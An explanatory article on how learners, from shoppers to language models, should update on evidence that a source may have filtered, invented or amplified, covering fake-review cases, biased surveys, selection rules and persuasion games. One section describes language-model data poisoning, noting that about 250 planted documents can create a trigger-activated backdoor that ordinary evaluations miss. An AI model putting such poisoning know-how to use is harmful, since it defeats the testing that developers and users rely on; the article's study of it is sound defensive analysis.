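# Learning from data that an adversary may have shaped

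## What shapes the evidence a learner receives

A learner is anything that revises its beliefs or behaviour in response to observations. Examples include a shopper reading product reviews, a statistical procedure that estimates an average from a survey, and a language model, whose internal settings change slightly with each batch of training text. Each learns only from the observations that reach it. Other people usually influence which ones do, and sometimes they want the learner to believe a particular thing.

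Several fields study parts of this problem under different names. Statisticians study selection bias, usually without assuming an adversary. Economists study what a seller or an expert will choose to disclose. Machine learning researchers study attackers who tamper with training data. In each case, the learner has to judge how much weight to give its evidence from the evidence alone.

### How an observation changes a belief

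In the standard account, which comes from probability theory, a learner assigns a hypothesis a *prior probability* before an observation and a *posterior probability* after it. The change from one to the other is an *update*. Its size should depend on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

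*Introduction to Bayes' Rule Odds Form*, an online tutorial, gives an example with 100 patients, of whom 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. A test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so 18 sick patients and 24 healthy ones test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has an 18 in 42 chance of being sick, or 43%, up from 20%. The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The prior odds of sick to healthy are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so multiplying them gives posterior odds of 3 to 4. A positive result would be just as informative if the rates were 60% and 20%, because only their ratio matters.

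Those two percentages depend on the testing procedure as much as on the patients. Suppose the clinic repeats every negative test until a positive one turns up, and reports only the last result. Everyone eventually tests positive, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a positive report should leave the patient's probability at 20%, even though the slip of paper looks the same in both clinics. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, from Read the Sequences, makes the point with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully mentions that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right posterior could be almost anything, since it depends on why the speaker chose to mention those three flips.

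### The evidence channel

The *evidence channel* is everything between the world and the learner that decides which observations arrive and in what form. It helps to break it into links. For someone thinking of buying a blender on the strength of its reviews, they are:

- **World.** How well the blender works for the people who own it.
- **Source.** The owners who turn their experience into a report, or the people who pretend to be owners.
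- **Selection.** The step that passes some reports on and withholds others. The rule behind it, known or guessed, is the *selection rule*.
- **Delivery.** The star average, the order of the reviews, the badges, the place in the search results.
- **Learner.** The shopper, who reads some of this and updates.

A party with a stake in the sale can interfere with the evidence at almost any stage. It can even act before any review is written, by sending hand-picked blenders to well-known reviewers, whose reports will then be sincere but misleading. Most interference happens later, though, and American consumer protection cases describe how it works in unusual detail.

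The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in January 2022 that the clothing retailer Fashion Nova used software that automatically posted four- and five-star reviews and held the rest for the company's approval. The company approved none of the held reviews from late 2015 until November 2019, so hundreds of thousands of less flattering reviews went unpublished during that time. Fashion Nova settled for $4.2 million. The complaint did not depend on any posted review being false. This is *filtered evidence*, meaning true observations chosen because they favour (or oppose) a hypothesis.

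An adversary can also invent evidence at the source. In a May 2026 complaint, the FTC and the state of Illinois accused a Chicago company, Premium Home Service, of posting made-up five-star reviews to dilute the one-star reviews of real customers. Most of the firms under review were also fictional. The Department of Justice, which filed the case, counted more than 15,000 fake business profiles on Google Search and Maps. If the allegation is right, a careful customer who compared three local plumbers may have been looking at three profiles of the same company.

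An adversary can shape evidence by repeating it, without lying or suppressing a fact. Amazon lets vendors group products that differ only in something like colour or size, and the grouped products share a page, ratings and reviews. In a February 2023 case, the FTC said that the supplement maker Bountiful had Amazon group new products with established ones that had different formulas. Honest reviews of one supplement then also appeared as evidence about another. Sales "spiked the second we variated the pages", according to an internal email.

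The new supplements also picked up the older products' "#1 Best Seller" badges. This is closer to amplification, which makes evidence harder to ignore without adding to it. Evidence can also be suppressed. The FTC quoted an email in which the founder of the skincare brand Sunday Riley told staff to open several accounts each on the retailer Sephora's site, leave five stars, and "dislike" negative reviews, because enough dislikes would get a review removed. The campaign therefore invented reports and also took over part of the selection by using a button meant for ordinary readers.

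These operations should be kept distinct because a check that catches one can be useless against another. Verifying each review would expose the ones Premium Home Service allegedly invented but would reveal nothing wrong with Fashion Nova's page. The US FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) makes similar distinctions, with separate sections on fake reviews, bought reviews, the suppression of reviews and fake indicators of social media influence.

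Sellers have a strong incentive to use fake reviews. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, describes a study of 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had solicited fake reviews in private Facebook groups. Although those sellers raised their prices, their unit sales rose by 27.2% on average, and honest competitors lost market share.

### Poisoning, backdoors and surprise

When the learner is a model in training, authors write the documents, companies collect and filter them, and the training procedure determines how often the model trains on each one. *Data poisoning* means placing examples in training data to change what a model learns. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cruder kind, which flips the labels on examples and makes the model worse overall. That general decline tends to show up in testing.

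A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. The trigger might be an odd word, a whole sentence, a style of writing or a faint pattern in an image. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. It assumes an attacker who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Ordinary evaluations can miss such a backdoor because the evaluators have no reason to include the trigger in their tests.

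Planted examples may not seem wrong to the learner. The natural measure of how wrong an example seems is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what it then observed. An outcome with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability one in a thousand carries about ten.

An observation gives more support to a hypothesis that predicted it when the learner had thought the observation unlikely. If a hypothesis guarantees some observation, its posterior is its prior divided by the probability that the learner had given to the observation. For example, a hypothesis at 1% rises to 50% if it guarantees something the learner thought only 2% likely and that thing happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses this to explain why Arthur Eddington's eclipse measurements, which showed starlight bending near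 the sun as Einstein had predicted, counted so heavily for Einstein's theory. A faked measurement can have the same effect on a learner that takes reports at face value, and such a learner will change its beliefs most in response to the reports it had most reason to doubt.

In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) gave small language models a stream of true and false claims and let each model train only on claims whose surprise passed a threshold. The models absorbed 99–100% of the lies about facts they had previously known. This was partly the effect of training on a stream that contains lies, since a learner that trained on the same number of randomly picked claims absorbed 88.9% of such lies, against 99.5% for the surprise-driven learner. Surprise measures how new a claim is to the learner, rather than whether it is true, and a lie about a known fact is surprising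 by construction, so the filter never screened one out.

### Noise and error

Even when everyone is honest, persistent surprise is ambiguous because it can come from noise or from something the learner has yet to learn. Someone predicting a fair coin will face one bit of surprise per flip however long they study it. This is *irreducible noise*, prediction error that remains however much is learned, and the technical literature calls the corresponding uncertainty *aleatoric*. *Reducible error* is error that more learning would remove, and the corresponding uncertainty is *epistemic*. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains that someone who knows the true probabilities exactly still faces the noise but has no epistemic uncertainty left. Agents designed to explore by seeking out surprise have got stuck watching random signals because they didn't distinguish the two.

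The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the learner can measure and represent. If the blender's ratings are a mix of fives and ones, the spread looks like differences in taste to a shopper who sees only the stars. A shopper who also sees serial numbers may find that one of two factories made nearly all the failed blenders, so most of the "noise" was reducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model that tracks more hidden variables can sometimes explain what another model treats as irreducible.

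### Why more data does not repair the channel

Most statistical guarantees assume that examples are independent random draws from the population the learner cares about. Independence means that, once the truth is fixed, one example carries no information about the next. Errors then tend to cancel, and the typical error of an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. A shaped channel can make the examples depend on one another, and it can also make them unrepresentative of the population.

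Copies of a report are not independent evidence. Ten copies of one report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should together multiply a learner's odds by 3, but a learner that counts them as ten separate reports multiplies its odds by 3^10, or 59,049.

Selection violates the assumption that the data are a random sample from the population. Suppose half of all buyers like the blender, and the shop is twice as likely to post a review from a buyer who liked it. About two-thirds of the posted reviews will then be favourable. A shopper who reads nine of them gets a rough estimate of 67% approval. Reading nine thousand narrows that estimate to within about a point, so the shopper becomes more confident in it even though the true figure is still 50%.

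A large survey can be less accurate than a much smaller one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. One recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 its estimate was about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. By May it was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, which had recruited by postal address and supplied internet access to members without it, was off by 4.2 points.

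Bradley and colleagues use an exact identity to explain the loss of accuracy. The error of a sample average is the product of three factors: the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that person; the square root of (N − n)/n, where n is the sample size and N the population; and the spread of answers in the population. When N is in the millions, the second factor is large, so even a tiny correlation causes a large error.

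*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) reports an average correlation of only −0.0044 between responding and voting for Donald Trump in a 60,000-person survey around the 2024 US presidential election, whose respondents had been matched to census data. Texas had 4,222 respondents and 11.4 million voters, so the middle factor is about 52. The spread is about one half, and the identity therefore predicts an underestimate of Trump's share of about 11 percentage points. The estimate from Texas's 4,222 respondents was no more accurate than one from 19 randomly chosen voters, and the estimate from Vermont's 85 was no more accurate than one from 12.

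As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to corrupt either survey. An adversary would aim for a much larger correlation, and would adjust it if the learner began to correct for it. The researchers found the errors by using data from outside the surveys, namely the official dose count and the election result. Nothing in the responses themselves revealed the errors.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalizes that observation as a small theorem. The setting is a world with two regions and a hidden fact that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Labels in region A are fair coin flips independent of the hidden fact, while every label in region B equals it. The learner must predict a label in region B, but all its data come from region A. Its uncertainty is exactly one bit after ten examples and is still exactly one bit after ten billion, though a single example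 from region B would remove it. Someone who knew the hidden fact would have no uncertainty, so this isn't irreducible noise, yet more data from region A will never reduce it. Adding some examples from region B helps only in proportion to their share of the data. If one example in a million comes from there, the learner needs on the order of a million examples before it can expect to learn much.

For a learner facing an adversary, region B is an *independent channel*, a second route to the same fact that the party shaping the first route does not control. The shopper could ask a repair shop. A learner without such a route, or without enough of one, has to reason about the channel it has, and three questions organise that reasoning:

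1. How was this evidence chosen?
2. Was it built to move me?
3. Does this persistent error mean that I am wrong?

These questions can have different answers for the same data. The Facebook survey does badly on the first but raises no suspicion on the second. The third is probably the hardest, because a learner expects neither an honest correction nor a well-aimed lie. The claims that Metales and Grabenheinrich streamed to their models included lies and genuine updates, where a fact the model knew had changed. They scored every claim by how strongly it clashed with the original model's own answer. A lie scored higher than a genuine update 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

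## Writing the selection of evidence into the update

The essay on filtered evidence from Read the Sequences describes a seller who hires a clever arguer to persuade a buyer to take a box that might contain a diamond. The buyer can't inspect the box, and the arguer isn't allowed to lie but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, so it seems wrong to ignore it. But if there are enough possible signs to choose from, an arguer who mentions only the favourable ones could make the buyer believe almost anything.

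The dilemma goes away once the buyer is careful about what they have observed, which is an arguer mentioning a stamp. How likely that was depends on the box and also on how the arguer decides what to mention. The buyer should therefore update on the report as an event, in four steps:

1. List the hypotheses about the world and give each a prior probability.
2. Write down the selection rule, which specifies what the source would have reported for every way the facts could have turned out.
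3. For each hypothesis, add up the probabilities of all the facts that would have led to this report.
4. Divide one sum by the other to get the likelihood ratio, and update on that.

People usually skip the selection rule, and it can matter more than the content of the report.

### Three heads out of ten

A coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/2, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. A reporter tosses it ten times out of sight and then shows the listener three tosses, all heads. (This is the clever arguer again, with ten possible signs and three mentioned.)

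If the reporter drew the three tosses at random, the biased coin had a (2/3)³ = 8/27 chance of producing this report and the fair coin had a 1/8 chance. The likelihood ratio is 2.37, the same as if the listener had tossed the coin three times.

Now suppose the reporter wants to show three heads and does so whenever the ten tosses contain at least three. A fair coin gives fewer than three heads in 56 of its 1,024 equally likely sequences, so it leads to this report 94.5% of the time. The biased coin does so 99.7% of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.05.

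If a reporter shows every head and no tails, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. The probability of exactly three heads in ten tosses is 1.6% for the biased coin and 11.7% for the fair coin. The likelihood ratio of biased to fair is 0.14, so the three heads are evidence against the bias.

| Selection rule | Chance of this report, biased coin | Chance of this report, fair coin | Likelihood ratio | Belief in bias, from 50% |
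|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw three at random | 29.6% | 12.5% | 2.37 | 70% |
| Show three heads if possible | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.05 | 51% |
| Show every head | 1.6% | 11.7% | 0.14 | 12% |

The last two reporters both favour heads and differ only in whether they would have shown a fourth head, so it matters whether a source had room to say more. Three good test results in a thirty-second advertisement are weak evidence for a product, but the same three on a web page with unlimited space may be evidence against it.

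The cherry-picked report still has a ratio slightly above 1, because a reporter can't always find three heads. *Read the Sequences* warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who dislikes an argument usually knows the best points on their own side already. They have no reason to suppose that their opponent is hiding more of them, so the opponent's facts keep their weight as evidence. The caution about one-sided arguments applies mainly to listeners who are new to the subject.

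### When the listener can ignore selection

People often don't need to model how data such as thermometer readings were selected. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the weakest general conditions under which a Bayesian can leave out the process that hides some of the data. The data must be *missing at random*, and the parameter governing what goes missing must be distinct from the parameter of interest.

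"Missing at random" is a misleading name for the condition that, given the values the listener can see, the probability of this pattern of seen and unseen values is the same whatever the unseen values are. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) sets out the proof. Let f(y) be the probability of a complete set of data y under some hypothesis, and g(m | y) the probability that the selection process leaves pattern m visible. The probability of what the listener received is the sum of f(y) × g(m | y) over every way of filling in the hidden values. If g doesn't depend on the hidden values, it comes out of the sum as a constant and cancels from the likelihood ratio, leaving only the probability of the visible data. For a Bayesian, *distinct* means that the listener would learn nothing about the hypothesis from the selection rule alone. *Model Uncertainty and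 Missing Data* (2024) proves that the same two conditions leave comparisons between whole statistical models unchanged.

A random draw of three tosses passes, because the results of the other seven had no effect on which three the reporter drew. A rule of showing every head fails, because any hidden toss would have been shown if it had landed heads. A rule of showing three heads whenever possible also fails, because the more heads there are among the hidden tosses, the more sets of three heads the reporter could have chosen, and the less likely this particular set was.

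A selection rule can depend heavily on the data and still meet Rubin's condition. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin until heads lead by three, then stops and publishes every toss. The reader can ignore this stopping rule because the decision to stop depended only on tosses the reader can see. If the experimenter had also thrown away a few runs that went badly, the published tosses would depend on hidden ones, and the reader would have to allow for that. This distinction resolves the contradiction that a commenter on the post *Deception by cherry picking* saw between the usual Bayesian advice to ignore such stopping rules and the advice to worry about clever arguers.

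The distinctness condition fails when the choice of rule is informative. If a drug company runs larger trials for drugs it privately believes in, a trial's size is evidence about the drug even if the company publishes every result.

Selection also stops mattering if the listener sees everything. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox due to the statistician Philip Dawid: a Bayesian posterior is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest in advance or picked it out after looking at the data. The posterior already uses all the data, so singling out the most striking part doesn't change it. Many frequentist procedures do need a correction for this selection, because they concern what would happen over repeated samples. Seaman and colleagues recount a related disagreement over a dataset with no missing values, which one statistician called missing at random and another did not. The first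 considered only the pattern of missingness that had occurred, which is enough for a Bayesian, while the second considered every pattern that might have occurred.

Rubin's condition is harder to meet when the source chooses between several true but overlapping statements. In the Monty Hall puzzle, one of three doors hides a prize. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, door 3 has a 2/3 chance of hiding the prize. If the host would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

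*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has a simpler example. Someone rolls a die and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", choosing at random if both are true. A listener who hears "1 to 4" and assumes only that the roll is one of those four numbers gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. But a roll of 3 or 4 leads to this announcement only half the time, while a 1 or 2 always does, so the correct probability is 1/6.

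Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that this problem is common. Taking a statement at face value is guaranteed to be safe only if the possible statements never overlap. If a source sometimes makes each of two overlapping statements, taking them at face value fails for at least one of them, unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. They also discuss a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, for any frequencies of reports, some ignorable selection process would produce them. The reports alone can therefore never show that selection isn't ignorable, although background knowledge about the world often can.

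### Cooper's method for learning causes

The four steps also work for hypotheses much richer than the bias of a coin. Cooper (2000), in *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection*, applies them to causal hypotheses. In Cooper's example, three of a town's seven people visited a fatigue clinic and so appear in its database. Each hypothesis is a diagram of causal links among five yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they have smoked and whether they have lung cancer.

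Cooper adds a variable to the diagram that records whether a person entered the database, and draws an arrow to it from fatigue. A prior describes how strong that arrow is. In the example, a tired resident has about a 90% chance of entering the database, and a resident who isn't tired has about a 1% chance. The other four residents now count as data too, because the analyst knows they didn't enter, even though nothing else is known about them. To score a causal diagram, Cooper sums over every possible combination of facts about those four people. With five unknown facts each, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the analyst doesn't know how many people stayed out of the database, the sum also runs over the possible values of that number.

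Cooper explains why an analysis must account for how patients were selected even when one only cares about the clinic's own patients. If two conditions both cause fatigue and are otherwise unrelated, a clinic patient who lacks one is more likely to have the other, since something made them tired. The two conditions will be correlated in the database even though neither affects the other in anyone, including the patients. A method that assumes a random sample may well infer a causal link between them.

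Cooper's approach can combine several sources by giving the selection variable a separate value for each route into the data. Patients from a smoking clinic, participants in an experiment and a random sample of residents can then all inform the same diagram. Cooper proves that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. However, the sum needs to cover only the variables that directly or indirectly affect selection, which reduces the work. The method also depends on the analyst's prior about who ends up in the database, and the data may do little to correct that prior.

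### When the listener doesn't know the rule

Readers of published research are often unsure what selection they face. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review of selective publication in economics, lists statistical significance, agreement with theory, surprisingness and plausibility as criteria that researchers or journals might be using. A listener in this position can treat the rule as one more unknown. The probability of a report under a hypothesis H is then an average over the candidate rules:

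P(report | H) = Σ P(rule | H) × P(report | H, rule)

For the three heads, suppose that the listener gives each of the three rules a probability of 1/3, whether the coin is biased or fair. The report then has a probability of 43.6% under the biased coin and 39.6% under the fair one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.10. Averaging the three rules' likelihood ratios instead gives 1.19, which is wrong because it counts every rule equally, including those that would seldom have led to this report.

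The same calculation updates the listener's beliefs about the reporter. The probability that the reporter's rule was to show three heads whenever possible rises from 33% to 78%, because that rule nearly always leads to three heads and the other rules usually don't.

This has an odd consequence for extreme samples. Suppose that the reporter has tossed the coin thousands of times, and the listener is 90% sure that any tosses on show are a random draw. The remaining 10% is for a picker who shows only heads and never runs out of them. If every toss on show is a head, the listener should update as follows:

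| Heads shown | Ratio for a listener certain of a random draw | Ratio with 10% on a picker | Probability of a picker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.16 | 1.78 | 46% |
| 10 | 17.8 | 1.15 | 92% |
| 20 | 315 | 1.003 | 99.9% |

The evidence for the biased coin is strongest at four heads and then weakens as more heads are reported. Twenty heads in a row from a fully trusted source would be overwhelming evidence of bias. Here they provide almost no evidence about the coin, but they establish that the reporter is picking heads. A picker who understood this would include some tails, and the next section covers sources that choose their selection rule strategically.

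People seem to reason partly in this way. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, showed 571 people a short article quoting two or three interviewees about either a political candidate or climate change. Readers were much more likely to call the journalist biased if the interviewees all agreed than if one dissented. But they were still more confident in the claim when the quotes were unanimous, averaging 82.8%, compared with 69.0% when one interviewee dissented.

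In a companion study, 566 people played the journalist and chose up to three interviewees to quote from a group of five, ten or fifteen, in which all but one agreed. Most included the dissenter, and they were just as likely to do so with one dissenter in fifteen as with one in five. Perfors and colleagues suspect that participants wanted to look impartial, but allow for other explanations. Whatever the reason, a reader who took the quotes for a random draw would underestimate the consensus, so a source's selection rule can mislead people even when the source has no stake in what they believe.

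Averaging requires a prior over rules, which may be hard to defend. *Robust Probability Updating* instead develops update rules for a listener who doesn't know the selection mechanism and won't guess at it. *Deception by cherry picking* suggests counting how much choice the source had. In its example, a coin has a heads probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and someone tosses it 2,000 times, then shows 100 of the tosses, including 70 heads. At face value that is 40 bits of evidence for the higher probability, since each head is worth one bit for it and each tail one bit against. If the source could pick any 100 tosses, it had so many combinations to choose from that the sample is almost no evidence. If the 100 tosses are consecutive, there were only 1,901 places to start, and choosing the best of those can account for about 11 bits. That leaves 29 bits, or odds of more than 500 million to 1,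 in favor of the higher probability.

The post conjectures that, in general, a listener can safely update by the face-value evidence minus the length of the shortest description of the data. This can't be quite right as stated, because a perverse source might show the run of heads only when the coin favours tails, and the run would then be evidence for tails. The bound works if the source is at least as willing to show the run when the coin favours heads as when it favours tails.

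### Why a correct model can't be led in a predictable direction

A listener whose model of the source is correct has a kind of guarantee, called *conservation of expected evidence*. Before a report arrives, the average of the beliefs that the listener might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the listener's present belief. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, derives this in a few lines. The probability of H is the probability of H together with E plus the probability of H together with not-E, so

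P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If a reporter shows three heads whenever possible and otherwise shows nothing, a listener who knows this rule expects to see three heads 97% of the time. Seeing them raises the listener's belief that the coin is biased from 50% to 51.3%. In the other 3% of cases, the reporter shows nothing and the belief drops to about 6%. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to exactly zero. No other rule would let the reporter raise the listener's belief on average either, as long as the listener knows the rule.

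The law concerns the listener's own expectations. Someone who already knows the truth can often predict which way the listener will move. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example in which a hypothesis starts at a probability of 50% and moves, on average, to 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. So the listener expects to move toward the truth but can't predict whether that will be up or down.

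Yudkowsky's example of breaking the law comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were thought to take care to appear virtuous. Running away and staying put both counted as proof too. Someone today makes the same mistake if they treat a company's denial as evidence of guilt and would have treated its silence the same way.

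The guarantee disappears when the listener's model of the source is wrong. Suppose the reporter shows three heads if possible, but the listener assumes a random draw and stays at 50% if nothing arrives. The listener's belief that the coin is biased then averages about 70% if it is biased and 69% if it is fair. The reports barely depend on the coin, yet they reliably raise the listener's belief by about 20 percentage points. Too much suspicion also causes errors. If the three tosses were a random draw and the listener assumes that the reporter showed every head, the listener's belief falls to 12% when it should have risen to 70%.

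Zack Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, points out that the error can grow without limit as the data grows. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 tosses. A reporter who shows only those tails can, without lying, convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

Comparing several reporters helps if only one of them is selective, since that person's reports will differ from everyone else's. Davis is more worried about pressures that lead many well-meaning people to leave out the same facts, because then no one's reports stand out. Davis suggests that people tell their listeners what they leave out, and writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". The facts stay missing, but a listener who knows the rule for leaving them out can correct for it.

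### Demski's argument that no computable listener can do it all

All of this assumes that the listener can carry out the calculation. Abram Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that in general no listener can, even one facing a speaker who never says anything false. The argument concerns a Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements, and it shows that the listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

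- **Rich hypotheses.** For any list of statements that a computer program could generate, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** The listener distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X", and is certain of X given that the speaker claims it. The speaker may leave things out but may not make them up.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1. The listener needn't see all the logical consequences of what it believes.
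- **Computability.** Some program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

To see why, suppose the speaker is slowly listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A listener with rich hypotheses gives this possibility some probability from the start, and that probability can pass 50% as the theorems come in. Say it reaches 60%. The hypothesis implies that the speaker will eventually state every theorem, so the listener must be at least 60% confident that any theorem not yet mentioned will be stated. Since the listener trusts the speaker, it must also be at least 60% confident that the theorem is true. By minimal consistency, any statement that the axioms refute gets at most 40%.

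A program that calculated the listener's beliefs could therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by checking whether the listener gives each a probability above or below 50%. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so the listener's beliefs are not computable.

The result is surprising because the speaker is so simple. A short program can generate the theorems, and the listener can predict each statement as it comes. The difficulty comes from connecting predictions about what the speaker will say to beliefs about what is true, which a listener must do to allow for filtering.

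One reader asked why the listener couldn't believe that the speaker will list every theorem and still be mistaken about which statements are theorems. People are in that position all the time. Demski replied that standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If a hypothesis implies a statement, the statement's probability given the hypothesis is 1 immediately, however long it would take anyone to work out the implication. This reply seems right, but it suggests that the standard theory is a poor description of any real reasoner.

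Another objection was that the difficulty comes from reasoning about everything an endless process will ever produce, rather than from filtered evidence, and would arise whether or not the speaker was honest. Demski answered that the proof does need honesty, but agreed that the result would be better framed as a limit on how richly a certain kind of prior over mathematical statements can learn. Both sides also agreed on a more modest claim, that a listener can't update perfectly on a speaker having said X, because that requires knowing why the speaker said it, which in the worst case means knowing everything the speaker will ever say.

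Weakening the trust condition doesn't help much. If the listener is only 90% sure of each statement the speaker makes, the same argument still works once the probability of the theorem-listing hypothesis passes about 56%. Giving up rich hypotheses avoids the problem, as the listener with the coin did by considering only three rules and ten tosses. But a listener who leaves the true rule off the list gives it a probability of zero, and no number of reports will raise it.

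## Reading evidence from a source with an interest in the answer

The reporters in the coin examples followed fixed rules, and the listener only had to allow for them. Many real sources instead choose what to report with the audience's reaction in mind. This gives them more ways to mislead, but a reader who knows what a source wants can often work out what it would have shown if the facts had been more favorable to it.

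### Why sceptical readers can force disclosure

In the simplest case, a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sceptical buyers will then force the seller to reveal everything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews what such "persuasion games" imply for markets and disclosure laws.

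Suppose that a lab gives every blender a score from 1 to 5, that all five scores are equally common, and that buyers will pay $20 for each point they expect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If no seller publishes a score, buyers expect a 3 and pay $60. A seller with a 5 could get $100 by publishing and a seller with a 4 could get $80, so both publish.
2. The silent sellers now have a 1, a 2 or a 3. Buyers expect a 2 and pay $40, so a seller with a 3 does better by publishing.
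3. This leaves the 1s and the 2s. Buyers pay $30 for a silent seller's blender, and a seller with a 2 publishes to get $40.
4. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers know it.

Economists call this *unravelling*, and it also applies to vague claims. If a seller proves only that the score is "at least 3", buyers should assume a 3, since a seller with a 4 would have proved that instead. The reader only has to assume the worst that the evidence allows, and doesn't need to estimate a selection rule.

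However, the argument can fail when disclosure is costly, a case Robert Verrecchia studied as early as 1983 (Bird and Frug, 2025, *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*). In the blender example, a $15 publishing fee stops the unravelling at the third step. A seller with a 2 would keep only $25 after publishing, less than the $30 buyers pay a silent seller.

### When the source may have nothing to show

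Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has a score. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explained why managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. Dye argued that investors can't be sure a manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

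Suppose scores now run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and some sellers have never had their blender tested but can't prove it. Tested sellers publish if their score is above a threshold t and otherwise stay silent. A seller right at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, so t has to equal the average quality of the silent sellers. If p is the share of sellers who are untested, this works out to

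t = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

If one seller in four is untested, the threshold is 33. Half of the silent sellers are then untested, with an average quality of 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average 17. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay every silent seller the price of a 33, and the honest untested sellers receive less because others hide their scores. Even if only 1% of sellers are untested, anyone with a score below 9 can hide among them.

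*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to witnesses, using former US attorney general Alberto Gonzales as an example. A questioner who doesn't know what a witness knew can't treat a failure to answer as an admission.

Readers can sometimes rule out the excuse that a source has no results to publish. If sellers had to register every test before running it, buyers would know who had a score and could go back to assuming the worst about anyone who didn't publish theirs.

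### When the source designs the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a source that can't hide its findings but can choose what to investigate. Their example is a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full results to a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so he convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

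An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that implicates every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the test implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means the defendant is guilty with probability exactly 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

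This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The judge's belief in guilt ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to the prior of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every spread of beliefs that averages to the prior can be produced by some test. The prosecutor exploits the fact that the verdict depends only on whether the judge's belief reaches 50%. When the test clears a defendant, the judge becomes certain of innocence, but the prosecutor loses no conviction because the judge would have acquitted anyway.

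The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everyone without any evidence would be right 70 times in 100. Following the prosecutor's test is also right 70 times in 100, with 30 correct convictions, 40 correct acquittals and 30 wrongful convictions.

A judge who could commit to a higher standard would do much better. If the judge convicted only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor's best test would implicate about 3 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. But the standard is hard to keep, because a judge who cares only about being right in the current case will want to convict on evidence that makes guilt 60% likely.

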